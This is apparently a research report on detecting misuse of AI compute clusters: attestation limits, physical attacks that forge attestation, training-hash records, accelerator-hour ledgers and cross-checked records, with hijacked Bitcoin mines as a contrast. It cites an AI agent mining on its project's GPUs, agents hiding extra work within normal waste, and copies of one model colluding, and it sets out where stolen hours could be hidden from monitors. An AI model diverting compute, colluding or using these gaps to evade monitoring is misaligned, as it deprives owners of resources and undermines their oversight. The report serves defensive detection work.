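### From one GPU to a whole cluster

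A GPU's report does not cover the server that sends it work. For that, Nvidia relies on Intel and AMD processors that can run a confidential virtual machine and encrypt its memory so that even the server's administrator can't read it. The processor signs a measurement of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. In Intel's arrangement, an Intel service checks the processor's evidence and an Nvidia service checks the GPU's.

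The newer Blackwell generation uses the same process and reports the same information for a single GPU, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes extending confidential computing to whole racks of the company's latest Rubin chips.

A cluster needs many of these reports. The 60 machines that trained Solar Open would have to produce 60 server reports and 480 GPU reports, and these still would not cover the network. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes similar checks for the company's recent network cards and its newest switch for connecting GPUs.

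On a server with eight B300 GPUs, a program on the host decides which GPUs can exchange data and by what route. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that the customer can confirm that the connections work, but can't verify that program, its settings or the routes it has chosen. Yin and Wang work at Phala, which develops software for confidential computing, so they have no obvious interest in exaggerating this gap. They ran a confidential job on two linked GPUs, but a fault in the host software prevented them from running one on all eight. They did not test links between servers, which any large training run would need.

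### Which claims the checks support

A check on a cluster could support four separate claims: that the chip is genuine, that its software is approved, that the job is authorised, and that the job does what its owner declared. Current products are strongest on the first, because a thief can't make another chip pass as an H100 without a key that Nvidia has certified.

The second claim depends on what the check measures and who wrote the approved list. Nvidia supplies approved values for its own firmware and driver. The owner has to decide what else may run. Nvidia's design for confidential containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs) can verify each one's signature, but a program with a valid signature can still be unsafe, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed.

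Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything a GPU check reports. The current version has 31 entries for each GPU, including its certificate status, its driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements match, and whether debugging features are enabled. No entry identifies the user, the job or its purpose.

An owner could get closer to the third claim by building on the second. Suppose a company's machines run only an approved training program, and that program accepts only jobs with a manager's signature. Attestation could then prove that a machine enforces this rule. But a researcher who starts 50 experiments a day would need 50 signatures, and a busy manager might well sign them without reading them. Anyone who stole the manager's signing key could also approve any job.

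The fourth claim is harder still to prove, because the same training program can produce an approved model on Monday and a private one on Tuesday if only the data and a settings file change. The program's hash would be identical on both days. The company could also measure the settings and data, but somebody would still have to judge whether they matched the stated purpose.

### Three kinds of misuse

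The table applies the four claims to three kinds of misuse.

| Case | Genuine chip | Approved software | Authorised job | Job as declared | Would attestation raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered system software | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, if it measures the altered part after the change |
| Stolen but valid credentials | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Approved agent misusing its machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

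Even in the first case, whether the alarm is raised depends on which software the intruder altered. Altered GPU firmware should fail at once, because it would lack Nvidia's signature. An altered host operating system would not show up in a confidential virtual machine's report, which leaves out the host because the design already assumes it may be hostile. To detect that change, the owner would need a separate measurement of the host's start-up, which many servers can provide through a security chip on the motherboard.

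An intruder might alter a monitoring library, as in the SANSAR case, after the server has started. The GPU's firmware and driver could still match their approved values, and a measurement taken at launch would still be correct. A restart would reveal the change only if the owner's check covered that library. Attestation could have caught SANSAR, but a company that bought GPU attestation and assumed it covered the whole machine would probably have missed it.

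The AWS campaign of November 2025 relied on stolen login details. Every chip would have been genuine, and the machines could have started with approved software before the attackers installed miners. A company can make stolen passwords less useful by accepting logins only from its own attested laptops, but that checks only the user's device and would not stop an intruder who already controlled one of those laptops.

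ROME, which mined on GPUs assigned to its own project, would have passed attestation as well. Nvidia states that confidential computing does not protect against threats inside the confidential virtual machine, including flaws in the application. An agent that writes and runs new programs inside the virtual machine is one of those threats. The owner could allow only approved programs, but then a coding agent couldn't run the code it writes and would be of little use.

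### How confidential computing can hide a thief

Confidential computing can make diversion harder to detect, because it hides a job from the people who run the server. Gu and colleagues measured part of this effect by reading all of an H100's control registers, which hold settings and status information that a host can normally read. About 8% of the registers returned a nonzero value in ordinary mode, compared with only 0.02% in confidential mode.

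Nvidia's design for confidential containers installs its usual GPU-monitoring software on ordinary machines but not on confidential ones. An insider could therefore hide an unauthorised job from the company's administrators better in a confidential virtual machine than in an ordinary one. The job would still draw power and use the network, and the scheduler would still show the machines as allocated.

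An owner can put a monitoring program inside the confidential virtual machine and include it in the approved measurements. Each attestation report would then confirm that the machine had started with the genuine monitor, and the host's administrators could not alter the monitor's readings. This may be the best use of attestation for detecting diversion, because it can make telemetry trustworthy even though it does not directly show what job is running. Attestation would not stop someone with full control inside the virtual machine from tampering with the monitor after launch.

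Yin and Wang found that a B300 in confidential mode did large calculations at 99.8% of its normal speed. A single program moved data between the server and the GPU at about a fifth of the normal rate, and a language model serving users lost between 13% and 27% of its throughput. In one test, changing one software setting recovered more than half of the loss. Most of the B300 figures come from single runs on borrowed hardware, so small differences between them mean little.

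Training across several servers could slow down more. Lablup's network can carry about 50 gigabytes a second for each GPU, while a single program on the confidential B300 moved about 12 from the GPU to the server. If gradients had to pass through the server to reach the network, each GPU could use only about a quarter of its share of the network's capacity. Running several programs at once raised the rate to 40 gigabytes a second, and newer hardware that lets devices exchange protected data directly may remove the bottleneck.

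### What the physical attacks broke

Confidential computing is designed to withstand an administrator who controls all of a server's software. In 2025, researchers published three attacks available to a stronger opponent, one who can also open the server and attach a device to it. The first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

The third worked on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that it required physical access, control of the operating system, and equipment that a hobbyist could assemble for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

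On a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, researchers recovered the key that its Intel processor uses to sign attestation reports. With this key they could sign false reports for servers that had no protection. They also presented a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own, so an unprotected job passed Nvidia's check. They did not need to break the GPU, because once the server's report was false, nothing reliable tied the GPU's report to that server.

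They also recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD processor. An attacker who can do this learns secrets that the owner released only because the machine had passed its checks.

The chipmakers replied that their products' security guarantees don't cover such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position on physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Nvidia's documentation also excludes most physical attacks and advises customers to keep servers in secure data centres. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update can't fix the underlying weakness in existing processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

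These replies are fairly reasonable for an AI company that guards its own building. A remote thief can't attach anything to a server, and neither can an AI agent without a human accomplice, though a technician could. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from listed processors in places known to be secure, which would be easy for an owner with a good inventory. The replies are much less reassuring for an outside inspector, because the operator under suspicion controls the building and has plenty of time.

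Gu and colleagues tested the link between server and GPU without opening the hardware. They found that Nvidia encrypted the contents of commands but left other details exposed, including some that control the order in which commands run. A hostile host could learn about the GPU's activity and might be able to repeat or omit commands. They could not assess the path that carries most ordinary GPU work because the software is closed-source. They reported these weaknesses to Nvidia. None would let a thief forge an attestation report, so they matter more for a customer's privacy than for detecting diversion.

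### Chips that keep a record of training

Several researchers have proposed hardware that would record evidence of training that could be checked later. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally save a hash of the model parameters in its memory. The company training the model would separately keep the data, settings and intermediate copies of the model from each training run.

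An inspector would later collect the hashes from a sample of chips and ask the company which training run produced each hash. The company would have to produce a stage of training with the same hash, and the inspector could repeat a short stretch of the run to confirm that the records were real. Shavit's scheme also tracks who buys the chips, since a company could otherwise train on chips the inspector didn't know about.

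Shavit had governments in mind, but an owner could use the same records to look for diversion. A hash that matched no approved run would be evidence of an unauthorised model, even if the job had an approved name and the machine had passed every other check. This could catch an agent that trained a second model inside its own job, if the snapshot covered the memory that held the second model.

The owner would not need to check every chip. Suppose a thief trains on 200 of a cluster's 10,000 accelerators, or 2%, and each of the 200 records at least one snapshot of the stolen run. If the owner checks *n* accelerators at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 200 is about

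1 − 0.98^*n*

A sampling check would succeed 95% of the time if the thief used 150 accelerators, but only about 14% of the time if the thief used ten. Sampling therefore works well against a large training run and badly against a small fine-tuning job.

Snapshots would also miss unauthorised inference with an approved model, because the parameters in memory would match the approved ones. Such inference includes the attempts a model makes during covert reinforcement learning, although the machines that updated the model would still leave unfamiliar hashes.

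*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara and colleagues, 2025) discusses a wider range of chip features. Chips might report how much computation a training run used, how the cluster was arranged, or where the cluster was. The paper came out of a workshop and leaves open many questions about how to build these features. Nvidia's current list of GPU claims includes no training record of the kind Shavit described, so an owner can't get one from ordinary GPU attestation today.

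The proposals for devices outside the chip have the most test results. Kimpson and colleagues mention taps that would monitor data passing between chips, but they prefer power meters, such as the one they simulated, because meters can be added to existing data centres and protected from tampering. They object that on-chip records require an inspector to trust hardware in the operator's hands. TEE.fail strengthens that objection, since an operator who can extract a signing key may be able to forge the record. An owner who suspects only an employee or an AI agent has less reason to worry about forgery, provided the suspect can't open the servers.

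Privacy is a smaller problem for an owner than for an inspector. A hash reveals almost nothing about a model, but repeating part of a training run requires the data and the parameters, which companies guard closely. An owner checking its own staff already has both, but a cloud provider would have to get them from its customers, who might refuse to share their unfinished models.

The cost would depend on how much data the company had to keep and how much training it had to repeat. Developers already save checkpoints, which are much of what the scheme needs, though they may not keep them for long. Repeating 1% of the Solar Open run would take about 6,300 accelerator-hours, or roughly $19,000 at $3 an hour. Small differences in rounding can prevent a repeated run from matching the original exactly, so the check would have to allow some error, but not enough for a thief to go undetected.

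Both attestation and on-chip records require trust in the chip maker. Nvidia certifies the GPUs, signs their firmware, publishes the approved measurements and runs the service that compares them. Intel's service also checks the server, but it relies on Nvidia's service to check the GPU. Anyone who could make Nvidia sign altered firmware, whether a dishonest employee or a government, might produce a GPU that passed every check while omitting part of its record. This danger is remote for a company trying to catch a thief on its own cluster, but much more serious for rival governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty, especially if one of them controls the chip maker.

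## What cluster records and accounts can reveal

An owner needs records of what the machines did and who requested it, because attestation doesn't show whether anyone approved a job. A cloud customer automatically receives one such record, the monthly bill. The provider bases it on the hours used and often sends it to someone who had no part in starting the machines. This check can fail, as when Marc Merrill's staff paid some of Ho's charges, but the bill still gives the customer an outsider's count of the hours used.

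A company that owns its cluster gets no such bill, because it has already paid for the chips. Suppose someone diverts 72,000 accelerator-hours in a month. At the illustrative price of $3 an hour, a cloud customer's bill would rise by $216,000. An owner would pay only for the extra electricity, which would cost at most $7,200 if a busy accelerator and its cooling draw one kilowatt and a kilowatt-hour costs ten cents. On the same assumptions, the monthly electricity bill for a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would be about $700,000, so few people would question the difference.

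Charging each team for its computing restores part of the check. But the charges come from the scheduler's records, so a thief who runs a job under a large project's name adds the cost to that project's account, where it may be mistaken for the project's own heavier use that month.

### A ledger of accelerator-hours

An owner can draw up the missing account as a ledger:

installed accelerator-hours = authorised jobs + idle time + maintenance and failures + unexplained hours

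For a cluster of 10,000 accelerators over 30 days, the left side is 10,000 × 24 × 30, or 7.2 million accelerator-hours. The table divides these hours in invented but plausible proportions.

| Entry | Accelerator-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised jobs | 6,120,000 | 85% |
| Idle time | 648,000 | 9% |
| Maintenance and failures | 360,000 | 5% |
| Unexplained | 72,000 | 1% |
| Installed | 7,200,000 | 100% |

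On H100s at 40% utilisation, 72,000 GPU-hours deliver about 10^23 FLOP, enough to train a dense model with 8 billion parameters on about two trillion tokens, or to run about 2,400 of the small fine-tuning jobs described earlier. The EU threshold is 100 times higher, so a thief who took 1% of this cluster would need about eight years to reach it. On a cluster ten times larger, taking 1% would reach the threshold in about ten months.

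Nobody measures the unexplained hours directly. They are what remains after the owner subtracts the other three entries from the total, so every mistake in those entries ends up there. Suppose the figure for authorised jobs is typically wrong by 1%, the figure for idle time by 5% and the figure for maintenance and failures by 10%. The errors are then 61,200, 32,400 and 36,000 hours. If they are independent, they combine to

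√(61,200² + 32,400² + 36,000²) ≈ 78,000 hours

A month without any theft could therefore easily end with 72,000 hours unexplained. For a theft of that size to be three times the typical error, the owner would have to reduce the combined error to 24,000 hours, or a third of 1% of the cluster's capacity.

Software can time a job to the second, so large errors would come mainly from how people classify the hours. For example, they might count a job as starting when the scheduler hands over the machines or when the first training step runs. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how long training jobs take to start, recorded more than 28,000 jobs on one company's cluster in a week. Together, the jobs requested over 700,000 GPUs, counting a GPU again each time a job requested it. If two records of those jobs differed by six minutes on when each one began, their totals for the week would differ by about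 70,000 accelerator-hours.

A thief can also make the accounts balance by having stolen hours recorded as idle time, hardware failure or authorised use. How much could be hidden in each category depends on how large it normally is and how much it varies.

### Idle and half-used machines

Some idle capacity is deliberate. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 machines as spares, which is nearly 5% of the total.

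GPUs can also sit idle while a job has them reserved. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) examined ten days of work on a research cluster with 319 GPUs, recorded in autumn 2024. Jobs that never used the GPU took up 2.82% of the GPU time that users had reserved. Most of that time went to jobs that lasted more than eight hours. In the example, the same share of the 6.12 million authorised hours would be about 173,000 hours, more than twice the suspected theft.

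Much more capacity was only partly used. An A100 GPU has 108 processing blocks, and Sheinberg and colleagues measured what share of them were active. The average across the cluster was 29%, and half of all jobs averaged under 5%. Nvidia's standard tool can report a GPU as 100% busy when only one block is working, so a second program on the same GPU might not change that reading. The ledger would not reveal the program either, because it records how long a GPU is reserved and not how much work it does.

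Better readings take little processing power or storage. Sheinberg and colleagues took readings ten times a second, using less than 1% of one processor core and storing about 1.5 gigabytes a day for each machine.

A university cluster probably has much more unused capacity than a company's training cluster. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a platform that ran large training jobs on 1,688 to 2,144 accelerators between March and early August 2025, with accelerators active for over 99% of the hours allocated to jobs. The two results aren't directly comparable, because an accelerator can be active without using all its processing blocks. But on a platform like SIGMA's, a thief who made another 1% of the allocated hours look idle would at least double the normal idle time.

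The size of a job also affects how easily covert work can be hidden. On SAKURAONE, a cluster that one organisation used to develop language models, jobs on 17 to 32 machines had a median GPU utilisation of 98.4% and spent only 1.1% of their time at low load. Small jobs spent most of their time at low load and were far more numerous, but large jobs took most of the GPU time (*SAKURAONE*, 2026). It would therefore be easy to hide a little work among small experiments, but hard to hide a lot.

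AI agents that run experiments add further variation in GPU use. *ComputeWise* (2026) measured how such agents used the GPUs they held in 148 runs of nine research tasks. Needed work took 52% of the time, unneeded work took 22%, and the GPUs sat idle for the remaining 26%. For one piece of training work, the most efficient run held its GPUs for 6.9 GPU-hours and the most wasteful for 14.7. An agent could therefore finish efficiently, use another seven GPU-hours for something else, and still total less than the most wasteful run. The tasks were small, but the study shows that detailed logs can separate needed work from waste, which a count of hours cannot do.

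### Interruptions and repairs

Large training runs are often interrupted. Lablup cites Meta's 2024 report on training Llama 3, which recorded 419 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or roughly one every three hours.

*Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) gives a simple formula for the cost of such stops:

effective training time = 1 − (S + F × R) / W

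S is the time the job takes to start, F is the number of failures, R is the average time to recover from one, and W is the total time from beginning to end. Recovery includes shutting the job down, loading the last checkpoint and repeating any training done since that checkpoint was saved.

Applying the formula to the Llama 3 figures shows that a small error in the average recovery time can hide a large loss. If each of the 419 interruptions stopped the whole run for ten minutes, together they took 5.4% of the 54 days, compared with 6.5% if each lasted 12 minutes. The difference is about 220,000 accelerator-hours, or 1.1% of the run. An owner who knows the average recovery time only to within two minutes can't tell whether those hours were spent on recovery or stolen.

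Recovery times vary by much more than that. On SIGMA's platform, the monthly average fell from 2.52 hours in March 2025 to 22 minutes in April, rose to 45 minutes in May and was under ten minutes by July. Recovery became faster because software took over detecting faults and restarting jobs, which had been done manually. Faster recovery saves money and leaves less unproductive time in which to hide a diversion.

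An insider may be able to take more by listing working machines as under repair. A machine on the repair list is not expected to run jobs, and nobody complains when it is missing. In the 10,000-accelerator example, someone who listed 25 machines with eight accelerators each as faulty for half the month would have the full 72,000 accelerator-hours in one block, with a fast network. SIGMA's average time for returning a faulty machine to service fell from about 56 hours to about five. Where repairs take about five hours, a machine listed for two weeks would be easy to notice, but it would not stand out on a cluster that waits weeks for spare parts.

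Failed jobs are less useful for hiding a training run. On SAKURAONE, most failures came early, before the job had used much GPU time, so a job listed as failed after three weeks on 200 accelerators would be unusual enough to investigate.

Even careful investigators can't always explain a stoppage. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) analysed 18 weeks of restarts on a cluster that answers users' requests. The cluster lost 2,967 GPU-hours to restarts on the same machines. In 4,443 cases the GPU had kept working, but another 1,319 restarts were ambiguous and accounted for a fifth of the lost hours. These ambiguous hours are few and nothing suggests theft, but they do suggest that some unexplained hours are normal.

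The owner's other projects can also interrupt a run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a language model whose main training ran for 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. The cluster was used for other purposes for 1.7 of those days, or about 250,000 GPU-hours, nearly 8% of the run. The developers subtracted that time to get an effective duration of 20.2 days. There is no reason to think the use was improper, but a diversion would look the same in such an account, so an owner would want all of that time matched to named jobs and approvals.

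Beam's developers also report goodput, the share of a run's time spent on training steps that contribute to the finished model. In a later phase that lasted 24.8 hours, goodput was 86.1%, which leaves about three and a half hours for faults, restarts and repeated work. Goodput doesn't measure how fast the steps run. A thief who slowed every step slightly would lower the run's utilisation but might leave its goodput unchanged, so an owner needs both figures.

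### Comparing records that different people keep

An owner can detect more by comparing records machine by machine than by adding up the whole cluster. Suppose a thief uses 72,000 of the 648,000 accelerator-hours that the scheduler lists as idle, and that an accelerator draws 100 watts when idle and 600 when busy. The theft adds 36 megawatt-hours, about 1% of what all the accelerators consume in the month, which is easy to miss. However, the accelerators listed as idle should have used about 65 megawatt-hours during those hours, and they used 101, over 50% more.

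*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) shows that this kind of accounting is feasible. The study, which was about waste, took readings every second from 756 GPUs in an academic cluster over 31 days, and separated the energy that jobs used from the energy that GPUs used when no job held them. An owner using the same method to detect a thief with administrator rights would want meters outside the machines, since the SANSAR miners falsified power readings taken from inside. The comparison needs only total energy, not the analysis of power rhythms that training detectors rely on.

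Several other records can play the same part:

| Record | Who might keep it | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Cluster operators | A job that nobody approved | Work started outside the scheduler |
| Job approvals | Project managers or finance staff | A job larger or longer than agreed | Private work under an approved name |
| Network traffic | Network staff | Heavy exchange between "idle" machines | A job that fits on one machine |
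| Storage use | Storage staff | Checkpoints that no project claims | A small model, or one saved elsewhere |
| Energy meters | Building staff | Load on machines listed as idle or faulty | Extra work inside an approved job |
| Repair records | The hardware supplier | A "faulty" machine that nobody repaired | Diversion of working machines |

A large training run would be hard to keep out of all six records, if only because it has to save large checkpoints to survive interruptions. The last column matters more for small diversions, especially one inside an approved job, which might not show up in any of the records.

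The comparison is worth little if one person controls both sides of it. Accountants address this problem with separation of duties, which means that the person who spends the money does not also approve the payment and keep the books. On a cluster, someone who can start jobs should not be able to approve them, edit the scheduler's log or adjust the meter data. A simple precaution is to copy each log entry immediately to a system where operators can add entries but can't change existing ones. A dishonest administrator would then need an accomplice to hide unauthorized jobs.

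Separate records can make a cluster harder to run. Lablup reports that several organisations shared the work on its cluster, and that nobody could have observed its production problems without a common system for collecting everyone's readings. An owner can use a common system and still keep records separate if every team can read the shared data but cannot change another team's.

AI agents complicate this arrangement because a company might let one agent submit jobs and another review them, as if they were separate employees. If both are copies of one model, they may make the same mistakes or cooperate in ways that two strangers would not, as OpenAI's agents did on their improvised message board. Until there is better evidence that such agents act independently, it would be prudent to keep at least one of the compared records, such as the energy readings, where no agent can access it.

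### The hijacked Bitcoin mines

Bitcoin mining is a useful contrast because a pool counts a mine's output all day. In November 2026, attackers used at least two methods to redirect mining machines, which kept running in their owners' buildings while someone else received their work.

On 14 November, attackers used Commander, the American mining company Luxor's software for managing large numbers of mining machines, to redirect customers' machines. CoinLab's *Luxor confirms Commander breach* (2026), which relays Luxor's statements from other news outlets, reports that the company's internal monitoring flagged the change. Engineers closed the hole in roughly two hours and began restoring the machines' settings. About 13 quintillion tries a second went to another pool, some 1.6% of the Bitcoin network's total at the rate given earlier. The hosting company CoreX Hosting was the first to report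 the changes publicly. Luxor's chief executive called the attack "AI-enabled", but the company has published no technical details to support this.

The other attackers rerouted internet traffic and impersonated the pool, without touching the machines or their management software. Miners on unencrypted connections then sent their work to the attackers. *SECURITY ALERT*, published on 25 November by the mining pool operator Braiins, lists 24 episodes since 7 November.

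| | Luxor, 14 November | Braiins, 7–12 November | Braiins, 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| Reach | About 64,000 machines | 120–400 sites per episode | 1,050–1,600 sites per episode |
| Tries a second | 13 quintillion | 0.04–0.17 quintillion | 0.6–1.9 quintillion |
| Length | About two hours until the fix | 1.5 minutes to 3 hours | 6–49 minutes |

The remaining episode, on 16 November, lasted three minutes, and investigators captured its traffic from three machines.

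In the Braiins case, the pool and the miners each held a record that the attackers had not altered. The machines were working at full speed, but their owners' pool dashboards showed no work arriving. Miners also reported that the pool seemed to be setting absurdly difficult targets. Braiins checked 30 days of its own records and found that it had never sent such targets to anyone. It then learned how far the attack had spread by looking for other miners that had vanished and returned in the same seconds as three affected machines in Brazil.

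Counting output did not make the cause obvious. Braiins says it was already investigating when the early reports came in, but the attackers struck again on 20 November at a larger scale. Five days later, the company still considered the threat active. Braiins sells the encrypted connections it recommends, so it has a commercial interest in raising the alarm, but the affected miners could easily contradict its detailed timings if they were wrong.

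Total diversion is also the easiest kind to notice. Suppose a mining machine sends the pool one share every five seconds, or 720 an hour. Shares arrive at random, so the hourly count normally varies by about √720, or 27, and an hour with no shares would be unmistakable. A thief who skimmed 1% would remove only about seven shares an hour, and the owner would have to count about 90,000 shares before the loss reached three times the normal variation. One machine takes about five days to produce that many, while a site with 1,000 machines takes under eight minutes. Even a 1% theft is therefore hard to hide at a large mine if the share count has not been falsified.

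An AI company has no comparable count for most of its work. The closest equivalent is the number of tokens a training job has processed, which the owner can use to calculate how much arithmetic the job needed. If a job should have taken one million A100-hours at its usual utilisation of 40% but took 1.05 million, its utilisation has fallen to 38%, which might mean theft, a congested network or a few overheating machines. Hourly output varies more across training jobs than across mining machines of the same model, which do nearly the same work every hour. A service that answers paying customers is more like a mine, because the tokens on customers' invoices provide a separate count of its output. Research experiments have no invoices to check against, and many produce nothing that anyone keeps.

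### What companies disclose and what an auditor could check

AI companies have disclosed parts of this system, but apparently no complete ledger. OpenAI's Control Room must depend on some central record of running research inference, though it does not cover training in the same way. Beam's developers published how much of a training run went to other purposes, and SIGMA's developers published idle and repair figures. These accounts are meant for judging efficiency, and none lists hours that nobody could explain. Companies may privately keep accounts that do, but they have little commercial reason to publish them.

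An outside auditor could check the top line of a ledger fairly well. Purchase invoices, a physical count and the certificates in the chips would establish how many accelerators a site contained. The electricity supplier's bills would provide a record of power use independent of the company. With access to the logs, the auditor could also confirm that the entries added up and that the people who ran jobs could not edit them.

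Sampling would avoid much of the error in the totals. The auditor could pick accelerator-hours at random, perhaps "accelerator 4,112 at 3 a.m. on the ninth", and ask for the job and approval behind each one. If 1% of all hours were unauthorised and had no approval, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling hours would be better than sampling jobs because, on a cluster like SAKURAONE, a random selection of jobs would consist mostly of small ones and could easily miss the few that used most of the accelerator time.

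The auditor would find nothing in the sample if the thief had a plausible approval for every hour. The auditor could interview the manager who gave the approval and compare the job's results with its cost, but this may not distinguish a private experiment from a failed one, since both may leave little to show. The auditor also could not rule out, from one site's books, that the company had another site or had rented machines elsewhere. These gaps matter most when the company itself is under suspicion.

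An audit may also come too late. Someone who diverted 1% of the largest known data centre could reach the EU threshold in about six weeks, so an annual audit would probably find the diversion only after the run had ended, and only if the company had kept the logs. Comparing meter readings with scheduler records every day would be much more useful for stopping a run, and an auditor could check that staff were doing this and following up discrepancies.
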